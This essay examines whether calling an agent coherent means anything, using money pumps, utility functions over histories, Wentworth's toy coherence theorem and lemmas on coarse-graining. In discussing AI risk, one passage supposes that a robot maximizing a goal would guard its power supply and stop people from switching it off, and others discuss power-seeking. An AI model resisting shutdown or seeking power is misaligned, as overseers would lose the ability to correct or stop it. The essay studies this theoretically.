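# Judging whether an agent is coherent relative to a natural ontology or level of abstraction

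## Why any behavior can be called coherent

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if its choices maximize a single utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Economists use coherence as a working model of consumers, many philosophers defend it as a requirement of rationality, and some AI safety researchers expect it of very capable machines. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are described in enough detail, every possible course of behavior is coherent, including behavior that no one would call purposeful. One response is to count only outcomes described in natural variables, such as the objects an agent holds, the resources it controls or the large-scale state of its surroundings. Whether this works depends on who or what decides which variables are natural.

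### Preferences, utilities and money pumps

A preference is a comparison between options. Ann prefers tea to coffee if she would take the tea when she could have either. A utility function represents a ranking by giving higher-ranked options higher numbers. If Ann ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 5 and 0, since only the order matters so far.

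The spacing of the numbers matters once Ann is unsure what will happen. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this as EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) U(o), where the sum is over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Suppose rain has a probability of one half, and Ann assigns a utility of 6 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 10 to staying dry without one and 0 to getting soaked. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it has 5, so she takes it.

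Modern theory derives these numbers from preferences rather than treating them as amounts of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 did this with representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The four usual axioms are completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity (an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), independence (mixing the same third prospect into two options does not reverse their order), and continuity (no outcome is so good or so bad that making it unlikely enough cannot offset it). If Ann is indifferent between coffee for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, we can assign utility 0 to water, 1 to tea and 0.7 to coffee. If she obeys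 the axioms, these utilities determine her choice between any two gambles over the drinks.

An observer who cannot ask Ann what she prefers has to infer it from what she does. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. For example, a shopper who buys apples when the same money would have bought pears reveals a preference for apples. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some well-behaved utility function explains a shopper's purchases if and only if the revealed preferences contain no cycle of a certain kind. Real shoppers can fail this test. A shopper who always buys the more expensive fruit might pay $10 for ten apples in a week when ten pears cost $9, and $10 for ten pears the next week, when ten apples cost $9. No utility function over baskets of fruit fits both purchases if more fruit is always better.

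The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it where it began with less money. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who has a choice of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay is large. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the academic holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson concedes that an academic who knew all the offers in advance would take the first swap and refuse the second. He then builds another sequence, with a bad trade at the start, that works even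 against a person with foresight.

### A utility function for every policy

All of these tests compare choices over a list of outcomes: drinks, baskets, contracts. Now let an outcome be a complete history, meaning everything the agent observes and does from the first step to the last. Take any deterministic policy, that is, any rule that fixes one action for each possible past, however pointless. Give each complete history a utility equal to minus the number of steps at which the action departed from the rule. A history with no departures has utility 0, a history with one has −1, and so on. Following the rule is then the best plan from every point:

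1. Suppose that k departures have already happened. Nothing can undo them, so no continuation has a utility above −k.
2. If the agent follows the rule from here on, it adds no departures, and the utility is −k whatever the world does.
3. So no other plan has a higher expected utility, and any plan with some chance of a further departure has a lower one.

The proof assumes nothing about the rule. It also holds when the world involves chance, because step 2 covers every way the world might go. If the history never ends, the count may become infinite, but weighting the first step by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and so on keeps the total finite. The utility function is not constant, provided that the agent could at some point have done something else. A constant function would also make every choice optimal, but only because the agent would be indifferent to everything. Requiring a non-constant function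 excludes that case but still allows this construction.

Most of the recent discussion starts from a version that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published in 2018. His function gives the value 1 to an action if the policy would take that action after the history so far, and 0 to any other action. The policy collects 1 at every step, and any rival policy collects less. Shah did not claim the idea as new. He pointed to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted to show that a suitable reward exists for any behavior a designer might want. They take the set H of acceptable histories and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. They add that a system may be unable to represent or learn such a reward in practice. That is a serious limit for their purpose, but it doesn't stop an observer from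 writing down such a reward after the fact.

The two scoring methods differ when a run can end early. Suppose a policy leads the agent to switch itself off at step three. Under Shah's scoring it gets 3, but an agent that departs from the policy once, stays on and obeys it for the rest of a ten-step run might get 9, so the policy is no longer optimal. Shah's version therefore needs a process that does not end early, or a rule that gives no reward after the first departure. Counting departures as losses avoids the problem, because an agent that follows the policy and switches off scores 0, while one that departs once and stays on scores −1.

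The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. *measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* starts from the intuitive idea that a coherent AI is near-optimal for some objective, but points out that every policy is optimal for some reward function over states and actions.

Shah's best example is a robot that only twitches, such as one made by wiring a random number generator to a set of motors. It does nothing to guard its power supply or to stop people from switching it off, as a robot built to twitch as much as possible would have reason to do. Its behavior still maximizes a utility function that gives the top score to whatever history actually happens, even one in which the robot breaks down on Tuesday. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an essay written in answer to Shah, accepts this point and extends it to every object in the universe,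 since each perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behavior and 0 to any others.

Shah was responding to some writers' argument that a very capable AI system would leave no exploitable inconsistencies for humans to notice, that it would therefore look to us like a maximizer of expected utility, and that such maximizers are dangerous. The twitching robot is a counterexample to the last step, since it too maximizes expected utility and nobody has reason to fear it. The argument therefore needs a further premise about the system's goals. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), AI Impacts agrees that coherence is consistent with any behavior. It still expects that a system that starts with ordinary preferences, such as for money, points or clicks, would become more purposeful as it became more consistent, because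 inconsistency wastes effort. The construction doesn't refute this expectation, which is about where real systems start and how they change. But the expectation depends on the system starting with "ordinary" preferences, and the construction provides no way to tell which preferences are ordinary.

A utility function of this kind is useless for predicting the robot's behavior, because one must already know that behavior to write the function down. It is also useless for judging whether the robot can be exploited. Shah remarks that it is hard to see the robot as having preferences at all, and if it has none, it makes little sense to ask whether a trader could exploit it.

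### What the construction exploits

Any behavior can be called coherent because we are free to choose what counts as an outcome. The academic with three contracts looked incoherent because the outcomes were contracts and cash. If the outcomes are histories instead, we can give the highest utility to the history in which the academic goes full circle through the contracts and pays the dean $60. The academic's behavior then maximizes utility. The shopper who always buys the more expensive fruit can be called coherent in the same way, if apples this week and apples next week count as different goods.

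Gustafsson considers this move as an objection to his own argument. Someone might prefer an associate professorship to a full one that they paid for when they could have kept it for free, yet still prefer a full professorship to an associate one when that history is left out of the description. Without limits on how finely we may divide outcomes, he says, any sequence of choices would be compatible with rationality. He therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He also argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept the contract for free, so his rule doesn't allow outcomes to be divided on that basis. But the rule relies on a judgment about what rationality requires to define the outcomes we then use to judge whether choices are rational. This need not be viciously circular if the case for indifference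 doesn't depend on the rule, but a critic who rejects that case will not accept the outcomes either.

Simply banning histories would rule out some reasonable preferences. A climber may want to reach a summit on foot, but a snapshot of her at the top does not show whether she came by helicopter. Shah grants that the representation theorem has more content when the outcomes are snapshots of the world, but adds that snapshots cannot capture everything people care about.

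An ontology is the set of things and variables someone uses to describe the world. A cashier's ontology contains banknotes and prices, while a chemist's contains cotton fibers and ink. A level of abstraction is how much detail a description keeps. For example, a wallet can be described as holding $20, two tens, or two tens with particular serial numbers. A coarse-graining is a map that treats several detailed states as one. Mapping wallets to their totals, for instance, treats two tens and a single twenty as the same state. An encoding is a particular way of labelling the states, and it need not follow any division that people care about. One could label wallets by whether the serial numbers inside add up to an even number. This is also a coarse-graining, with only two values, so a coarse description can be as strange as a fine one.

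Suppose a man pays one cent to swap a ten-dollar note for another, then one more cent to swap it back. Measured in dollars, he has lost two cents for nothing. But if he collects banknotes and wanted to hold the second note for an afternoon because it had a rare serial number, the two cents were worth paying.

### Who or what fixes the variables

The proposal is to judge coherence only after a suitable coarse-graining. Let f be a map from complete histories to coarser outcomes, such as the sum of money at the end. An agent is coherent relative to f if its choices maximize the expected value of u(f(h)), where h is the history and u is some non-constant function. If f keeps every detail, every policy counts as coherent. If f sends all histories to one outcome, u must be constant, so the definition doesn't apply. Between these extremes, coherence may be informative, but it can still be trivial.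 For example, if f records only a bank balance that a robot's twitching never affects, all of the robot's options tie and it maximizes expected u by default. A judgment of coherence is therefore informative only if the agent's choices could have changed what f records.

The answer then depends on f, which might come from three places. The first is the observer. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system seems goal-directed to you if you predict it best by modeling it as an expected utility maximizer. "Best" may mean fastest or shortest to write down. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot as well as one that models the whole universe and then looks up which twitch scores 1, and it is far shorter, so the robot does not seem goal-directed. Shah replied that this test is too broad for finding dangerous systems, because many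 of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as having goals. The variables also differ between observers, which the essay accepts in the hope that people are similar enough for this to matter little.

We might also judge an agent by the differences its own model represents. A banknote collector distinguishes serial numbers, for example, and a cashier does not. We can ask a person which differences they see, but this is harder to establish when we know an agent only by its behavior. If a man pays to swap two notes, either he sees a difference between them or he has blundered, and his choices fit both explanations. To rule out a blunder, the observer has to assume that the man chooses coherently, which is what the observer is trying to test.

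The variables might instead come from the structure of the world. Money adds up, other people accept it, and it buys most other things, whatever the observer or the agent thinks about it. The pressure of a gas predicts how the gas will behave, while the position of one molecule predicts almost nothing. These variables don't seem to depend on anyone's choosing them. But a variable can summarize the world well without being what a given agent's choices are about, so a separate argument is needed to show that the agent's choices are about it.

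We apply the proposal to ten cases, from a person who trades pizza toppings in a circle to language models that researchers ask to rank outcomes. In each case we keep the behavior the same and change how we describe the outcomes. If this changes whether the agent counts as coherent, we ask whether the variables came from the observer, the agent or the world, and whether choosing them required already believing that the agent was coherent or incoherent.

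## Circular trades between pizza toppings, measured in money

Suppose an agent has a pepperoni pizza and $5.00. It will pay one cent to swap pepperoni for mushroom, one cent to swap mushroom for anchovy, and one cent to swap anchovy for pepperoni. After one round it has pepperoni and $4.97. After ten rounds it has pepperoni and $4.70, which is 30 cents less than if it had refused every trade.

Let an outcome be a topping together with a sum of money, and suppose that some utility function u over these outcomes explains the agent's choices. Every swap it pays for must then lead to an outcome at least as good as the one it gave up. For the first round this means:

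u(pepperoni, $5.00) ≤ u(mushroom, $4.99) ≤ u(anchovy, $4.98) ≤ u(pepperoni, $4.97)

Pepperoni with $4.97 would therefore have to be at least as good as pepperoni with $5.00. If more money is always better with the same topping, this is false, so no such function exists. The proof doesn't assume that a cent is worth the same at every balance or with every topping. It needs only one round of trades, and the other nine just add to the loss.

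Suppose instead that an outcome is the list of swaps the agent has made and the money it has left, and that it scores two points for each swap and one for each cent. Each swap adds two points and costs one cent, so the agent should accept them all, and ten rounds take it from 500 points to 530. This function is not constant, and more money is still better for any given list of swaps. The circular trades therefore rule out a utility function over toppings and money, but they are consistent with one over histories of swaps and money.

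Further offers can help distinguish these explanations. An agent that enjoys swapping for its own sake should also pay to swap in reverse, from mushroom to pepperoni, while an agent with circular tastes should refuse. But an observer can still describe the second agent as coherent by assigning it a utility function that rewards swaps only in the direction the agent prefers.

### Reading preferences from payments

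Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar circle in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays one cent to switch from mushroom to pineapple, then switches to onion and back to mushroom for free, ending with the original pizza and one cent less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. Any of the six ways to rank the three toppings without ties would have avoided this loss, so the example gives no reason to prefer one topping to another.

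The payment also lets the observer distinguish preference from indifference. If all three swaps were free, a diner who strictly preferred each new topping would behave just like one who didn't care what was on the pizza. A diner who pays for a swap isn't indifferent, as long as they care about the money.

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called money a "measuring stick of utility" because more of it is better, other things equal, and because amounts add across decisions, whatever the money buys. An observer can therefore infer an agent's other preferences from what it spends. If the agent pays to swap pepperoni for mushroom, it prefers mushroom. The agent fails the test if it could have reached the same state for less money however the world turned out.

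Suppose the agent starts with $5 and notices its balance only to the nearest dollar. Ten rounds cost it 30 cents, which it does not notice, so it might consider every outcome so far equally good. On the last swap of the seventeenth round, its balance falls from $4.50 to $4.49, and the rounded balance falls from $5 to $4. Its earlier swaps have already committed it to ranking all three toppings equally at $5, so it has given up what it sees as a dollar for nothing. If the record did not keep past payments, no number of rounds would reveal this.

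Wentworth uses the measuring stick to answer the complaint that coherence theorems are empty because everything maximizes something. Once we fix the stick and the things to be measured, some behavior fits no utility function. He grants that the pizza agent might still have a utility function over its history of swaps, though he calls such a function silly. But a function that gives two points for each swap and one for each cent meets both of his conditions on money. Measuring in money therefore doesn't rule this function out, and the observer still has to decide that the agent's choices are about toppings.

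An agent's choices can fit a consistent price even if it doesn't want money for its own sake. Yudkowsky's example is Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who cares only about saving lives. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert buys the liver and refuses the machine, he could have saved more lives for less. If he never makes this kind of mistake, his choices fit some consistent price for a life, even if he has never thought of one. More than one price may fit. For example, if he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000 and sees no options in between, his choices fit both $510,000 and $590,000. A single price may not fit his choices about large purchases, since he may have to refuse one that saves lives at a low price but costs more than his whole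 budget.

Losses from circular trades can also be measured in goods other than money. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with one orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with. No relative price of apples and oranges fits her trades. We can tell that she has lost without deciding what an orange is worth, as long as we assume that she prefers more apples to fewer.

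What people pay for can mislead an observer about what they like. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) imagine two people who would take a mushroom pizza they don't want because vegetarians nearby will swap sausage pizzas for it. Someone who saw only the first trade would conclude that they like mushrooms. If the vegetarians then went home, the pair might pay to get their old pizza back, completing a circle through bad luck. This is why the test is whether the agent could have done better however the world turned out. One circle that cost a cent is weak evidence of incoherence, but thirty paid swaps with no change in the offers are much stronger evidence.

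Wentworth returned to the complaint in 2024. He agreed that we can represent any system as a maximizer that uses its resources perfectly, if we can invent resources to suit it. But this doesn't make the system efficient with money, energy or anything else we already care about. The robot that only twitches wastes nothing if the resource is the number of twitches made. But if the resource is battery charge, and we also record the state of the room, the robot wastes a lot, because it could have lain still and left the room the same while using less charge.

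This answer restores some content to the theorems, but the observer still chooses the variables, since the resources are the ones "we" care about. The list of resources matters as much as the choice of any one of them. A courier who drives fast is wasteful if we count only fuel, but may be efficient if we also count time, because driving slower would save fuel only by taking longer.

### Finding a resource without an agent

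Wentworth hopes to go further, with a theory that starts from physics and tells us which physical systems contain agents, without assuming anything about agents. He asks what program we could run on a simulated world with unfamiliar physics to list its resources. Defining a resource as whatever the goal-directed agents in that world try to get would be circular, because we wanted the resources in order to find out which systems are goal-directed agents.

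Wentworth's solution is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate goals serve almost any final goal. A person who wants to build hospitals and a person who wants to collect stamps both benefit from more money and energy. Wentworth therefore expects a wide variety of agents to want such resources, and a system that throws them away to be worse at steering the world into the few states it aims for. On this view, we lose little by ignoring "maximizers" whose performance can't be measured in resources, such as a rock that is excellent at being a rock. He describes this as an intuitive argument that still needs a mathematical version.

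If we establish that a good is useful for many goals by surveying what agents want, our reasoning is circular, because we have to find the agents first. We could instead compare which final states are possible with different amounts of the good. Suppose two situations differ only in that a person has $10 in one and $5 in the other. With $10, the person can give half away and so reach every final state they could reach with $5, but they can't reach every final state with $5 that they could with $10. Having $10 is therefore at least as good for any goal about the final state, including the goal of dying poor. This test needs no facts about what anyone wants, but it works only for goals about final states. Someone who has vowed never to own more than $5, for example, has already broken the vow by starting with $10.

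The test requires us to say who holds the money. More money in an enemy's hands can make an agent worse off, so we must measure the money under the agent's control, which requires first deciding where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. A program could avoid choosing a boundary first by trying many in the simulated world and listing the resources for each, but we would then need a further reason to prefer one boundary to another. In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth looks for resources among the few quantities, such as dollars and items produced, that connect separate local decisions. In the discussion below the essay, he concedes that such quantities must also meet conditions, related to ownership and adding up, that he could not yet state.

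The test also gives no answer when neither set of reachable states contains the other. Someone with $10 can buy lunch, while someone with $5 and a ladder can get onto the roof. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models power-seeking in decision theory and finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. To compare the ladder with the extra $5, we would have to say how many goals each one serves. That count depends on how we describe the goals, so the program would need an ontology for goals before it could find the resources.

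Something can also be useful for most goals without being a measuring stick. Knowledge helps with almost everything, but it does not add up the way money does, because learning the same fact twice is no better than learning it once, and a teacher who passes on a skill still has it. A person who understands engineering, fundraising and other people may be about to succeed at a large project while owning nothing. An agent could therefore have a great deal of power that we cannot measure by its spending.

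An agent that earns $1,000 a day and loses 30 cents of it on circular pizza swaps fails the test. A careful agent with only $10 passes, although the first agent can change far more of the world. A trader taking a cent per swap would have to make 100,000 swaps a day to use up the first agent's income. As Wentworth argues, waste limits what an agent can do, but an agent can make up for waste by gathering more resources. The first agent is incoherent relative to toppings and money, but we can infer little from that about how capable or dangerous it is.

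A measure of approximate coherence would help here. Wentworth knew of no theorems about it when he gave his 2024 answer, but another participant in the discussion sketched one. Suppose that no alternative policy would leave the agent more than 30 cents better off in every possible state of the world, and that the agent can choose between policies at random. Then for some assignment of probabilities to those states, its policy comes within 30 cents of the best possible expected balance. We can therefore call the rich agent nearly coherent, at least while its losses stay small. The result assumes we already have a utility for each state, here the balance in dollars, so it can measure the waste but doesn't help us identify the resource.

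### Avoiding the pump without a utility function

The pizza agent loses money because it strictly prefers each topping to the one before. Other agents have incomplete preferences. For example, an agent might have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, and still have none when a cent is added to either one. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would take whichever topping came with the cent. No utility function represents incomplete preferences.

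A trader seems able to exploit the gap. The agent starts with a pepperoni pizza and $5.00 and swaps the pizza for an anchovy one at no charge. The trader then offers the pepperoni back for one cent. The agent has no preference between anchovy with $5.00 and pepperoni with $4.99, so it may accept, which would leave it with its original pizza and one cent less.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it turned down earlier. It has turned down pepperoni with $5.00, so it refuses pepperoni with $4.99 and keeps the anchovy. Thornley argues that this rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the coming trades. Such an agent would not make a trade if every option after it were worse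 than one it was giving up.

The agent with circular tastes could also adopt the rule, but it would save its money only by acting against its own preferences. After two swaps it holds anchovy and $4.98, and the rule forbids it to switch to pepperoni and $4.97, which it strictly prefers.

Thornley's rule matters for the measuring stick because it separates two things that the pizza cycle runs together. An agent that follows it wastes no money, yet its choices may fit no utility function over toppings and money. Put two copies of the agent in separate rooms:

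1. The first copy starts with pepperoni and $5.00 and swaps it for anchovy at no charge. If a utility function explains this, anchovy with $5.00 is at least as good as pepperoni with $5.00.
2. The second copy starts with anchovy and $5.00 and pays a cent for pepperoni, which it has never turned down. Pepperoni with $4.99 is then at least as good as anchovy with $5.00.
3. It follows that pepperoni with $4.99 is at least as good as pepperoni with $5.00, which is false if more money is better.

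Neither copy could have gotten the same pizza for less money. We can therefore detect a wasteful agent by tracking its money, but an agent that passes this test may not have a utility function over the things we measured.

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that a trader can swap two incomparable goods in whichever direction completes the money pump, since an agent with no preference between them won't object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule refuses any swap that would leave it worse off than an option it has passed up. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of something that steers the future powerfully, avoids dominated strategies and still doesn't fit the standard theory. Thornley described an agent with a gap in its preferences and said we could imagine it as powerful as we liked. His example shows that such an agent is consistent, but it isn't evidence that anyone would build one or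 that training would produce one.

Wentworth and Lorell offer a more detailed reason to expect the gaps to close. Two people, John and David, share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom, and John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If no one offers a direct swap from mushroom to pepperoni, they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. So before trading begins, they sign a contract in which each gives up one veto with a certain probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain, and the pair now acts on a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single system with incomplete preferences has a similar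 reason to fill in its gaps.

Thornley answered that the vetoes cause the problem, because they make the pair consider one trade at a time. He proposed that an agent should refuse any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every one of its rankings and better by at least one. Under this rule, an agent that knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will make the first swap without a contract. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the first swap as a gamble. If the chance of a later pepperoni offer is one half, and the agent would accept it with probability p, then swapping gives pepperoni with probability p/2 and anchovy otherwise. And an agent that doesn't know it missed an offer has no reason to change its preferences. This last point does not apply if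 the gaps in the agent's preferences are filled before it makes any trades, which Wentworth and Lorell suggest a designer, evolution or a training process might do.

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a version of Thornley's claim. His agent can pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. He shows that this agent never knowingly ends up worse off than it could have been, even when chance affects what happens. Each choice restricts later ones, so the rule might slowly give the agent complete preferences. For agents that cannot foresee the structure of their decisions, he proves that no gaps in their preferences close unless new options appear. Even then, the number of options that cannot be compared with one another permanently limits how far the gaps can close.

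Petersen argues that an agent that can plan ahead does not acquire a preference by choosing a plan. He imagines a mule standing between a bale of hay and a bucket of water, which it cannot compare. It picks one arbitrarily and starts walking. One critic responded that the mule still completes its preferences, but does so when it picks a plan. If it picks the hay, an observer can predict every later step by assuming that it prefers hay, although it was just as willing to set off towards the water.

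## The same choices with states merged or kept apart

Suppose an agent holds a cookie, a carrot or a pizza, and always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. The swaps are free, so we can't point to lost money as a sign of a problem. John Wentworth uses this agent in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) to show that no goal about which food it ends up with can explain its choices. The argument depends on treating a cookie at the end as the same outcome however the agent got it.

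### Values that must agree from one step to the next

Wentworth starts with a game in which a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns. On each turn the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that doesn't apply, or that would take the number outside that range, does nothing. Only the final number earns points.

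To play well, the player can work backwards and fill in a table of the best score still obtainable from each number at each turn. If a final number n earns n points, then 97 with one turn left is worth 99, because the player can add 2. From 23 at turn 5, the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the table must satisfy

V(23, 5) = max{V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)}

The general rule is the Bellman equation, here for an agent that collects nothing along the way:

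V(s, t) = max V(s′, t+1), over all states s′ that the agent can move to from s

A state is worth as much as the best state the agent can move to next. The agent's goal enters only at the last step T, where V(s, T) equals u(s), the utility of ending in s. The equations for earlier steps depend on which moves are possible, so we can check them without knowing what the agent wants. We can also check them one at a time, as we can with a table of Fibonacci numbers. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so if 3, 5 and 11 appear in a row, we know an entry is wrong without reading the rest.

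We usually can't read such a table inside an agent, but we can ask whether any table would explain its choices. Let the agent swap at step 1 and look at the values of the three foods at step 2. The answer depends slightly on how we treat ties. Wentworth considers two conventions:

1. The agent picks at random between options of equal value. An agent that always makes the same swap then has no ties, so V(carrot, 2) > V(cookie, 2), V(pizza, 2) > V(carrot, 2) and V(cookie, 2) > V(pizza, 2). Together these make the cookie worth more than itself, which is impossible.
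2. The agent never picks a lower value over a higher one, but may do anything when values are equal. Each ">" becomes "≥", and the three foods must all have the same value.

Under the second convention, a non-constant utility function can still fit the agent's choices if there are other outcomes, such as a sandwich that the agent would take over all three foods. If there are only the three foods, the only utility functions that fit are constant, meaning the agent is indifferent among them. We use the second convention from here on, because the first would count someone as incoherent for liking two cakes equally and always taking the one on the left.

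### The toy theorem

Wentworth generalized the example four months later in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). At each step the agent observes the complete state and picks an action, which may depend on the state and the time. The state and the action together fix the next state, with no element of chance. Only the state at the last step has value. The theorem has two parts:

- Some policies are not optimal for any values of the final states, unless all final states have the same value.
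- These are exactly the policies whose inconsistent revealed preferences connect all the final states, directly or through a chain.

One reader illustrated an inconsistent revealed preference with a building where a front door and a side door each lead to two prize rooms, A and B. An agent that goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door has chosen each room over the other, so the rooms must have equal value.

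The cookie agent never does this. No two foods give it the same pair of options, and its choices conflict only when we follow them around the whole circle. In the last step of the proof, Wentworth counts such circles as inconsistencies too, and the theorem needs this wider meaning of inconsistency. A short proof covers both cases. We consider only final states that the agent can reach, and draw an arrow from X to Y whenever the agent ends in X from some situation where it could have ended in Y.

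1. If the policy is optimal, each arrow from X to Y means that u(X) ≥ u(Y).
2. If we can follow arrows from every final state to every other, these inequalities force all the values to be equal.
3. Otherwise, there is some X from which the arrows don't lead everywhere. Give utility 0 to X and to every state that the arrows lead to from X, and 1 to the rest. No arrow leads from a 0 to a 1, so the agent never ends in a 0 when it could have had a 1. The policy is optimal for values that are not all the same.

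By the theorem, some agents that stay put are also incoherent. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal in every state only if all states are equally good. A person who keeps whatever food they are handed, even though they could swap it for any other for free, is therefore as incoherent over foods as the one who swaps in circles. Thornley's agent with gaps in its preferences might behave this way.

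If the policy is only approximately optimal, always coming within ε of the best possible result, each arrow means only that u(X) ≥ u(Y) − ε, and the values of the three foods can differ by at most 2ε. Wentworth thinks it is easy to extend the proof to cases where chance affects the next state, but the proof fails if the agent sees only part of the current state.

The theorem also assumes that the agent gets no reward before the end. Without that assumption, we can make any table of values satisfy the Bellman equation by giving the agent a reward of V(s, t) − V(s′, t+1) for moving from s to s′. If we then subtract one point from the reward for every move that a given policy avoids, that policy becomes the only optimal one. Wentworth compares this to electric fields, which can take any form if we place charges freely but must obey strict equations in empty space. He concludes that coherence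 is a nontrivial condition for agents that plan for distant results. Many agents also care about what happens along the way. One reader gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and also wants to act honorably throughout.

### Three descriptions of the same swaps

The agent now has 100 cents and three chances to swap, and each swap costs one cent. It swaps every time, whatever food it has. If it starts with a cookie, it ends with a cookie and 97 cents.

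Suppose the final state records only the food. An agent that starts with a cookie could have ended with any of the three foods and ends with a cookie, so the cookie must be at least as good as the others. The same reasoning applies if it starts with a carrot or a pizza, so all three are equal and the agent is incoherent. This verdict depends on what the agent does from every starting point, because someone who saw only the run that began with a cookie could conclude that the agent prefers cookies.

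If the final state records both the food and the cents left, the agent becomes coherent. Swapping at every chance is the best way to maximize a non-constant utility function, minus the number of cents left, as it would be for someone trying to get rid of their money. To count the agent as incoherent again, we also have to require, as in the pizza case, that more money is better when the food is the same.

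If the final state records the full history, the agent is coherent even with this requirement, because the same list of swaps always leaves the same number of cents. The utility function that counts departures from a policy can then be used, since the final state contains everything needed to count them.

A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* saw that the last case is general. If an agent can never return to a state, and there is at most one path between any two states, then every deterministic policy passes the test, because we can give high values to the states the policy leads to and low values to the others. The reader applied this to language models, taking the text so far as the state. Each step adds a token (a word or piece of a word), and there is only one way to get from a text to a longer one that begins with it. Every language model therefore counts as coherent, which the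 reader found unsatisfying. The reader wondered whether natural abstractions or the model's own world model could serve as states instead, but did not work this out.

### Refining excuses and coarsening condemns

We can now make the definition of coherence relative to a coarse-graining f exact. Some utility function u over the outcomes of f must meet two conditions:

1. From every situation, the policy achieves the highest expected value of u(f(h)), where h is the complete history.
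2. The function u is not constant over the outcomes that the agent's choices can affect. That is, in at least one situation, two of the agent's plans have different expected values.

The second condition disqualifies a function that depends only on a bank balance that a robot's twitching never changes.

One description is finer than another if it keeps every distinction the other makes. If g is finer than f, some map m turns each outcome of g into the matching outcome of f, so f(h) = m(g(h)) for every h. For example, if g records food and cents and f records only food, m deletes the cents.

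**Lemma.** A policy that is coherent relative to f is coherent relative to every finer description g.

**Proof.** Let u be a utility function that makes the policy coherent relative to f, and let w(x) = u(m(x)) be a utility function over the outcomes of g. Then w(g(h)) = u(m(g(h))) = u(f(h)) for every history h, so every plan has the same expected value under w as under u. The policy is still optimal, and any two plans that had different expected values still do.

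So a policy that is incoherent relative to g is incoherent relative to every coarser description. Refining a description can make an incoherent policy coherent, but never the reverse. For example, the agent that always swaps is coherent relative to cents alone, since it always ends with as few cents as possible, so by the lemma it is also coherent relative to food and cents. It is incoherent relative to food alone, which the lemma allows because neither food nor cents refines the other.

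If the agent has a choice to make, every deterministic policy is coherent relative to the full history, and none is coherent once we merge all outcomes into one. So if we start with the full history and merge outcomes a few at a time until one is left, the verdict changes exactly once, even for a sensible agent. For example, someone who drinks coffee in the morning and refuses it at midnight is incoherent if the description ignores the time of day. To learn anything from the verdict, we need a reason to stop merging at one point and not at another.

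The lemma covers only the merging of states, and an extra condition on the utility function can reverse the effect. Suppose someone who wants a pizza pays a cent for one they could have had for free. They are coherent relative to a description that records only food. If the description also records money, and we require that more money be better, they are incoherent relative to it.

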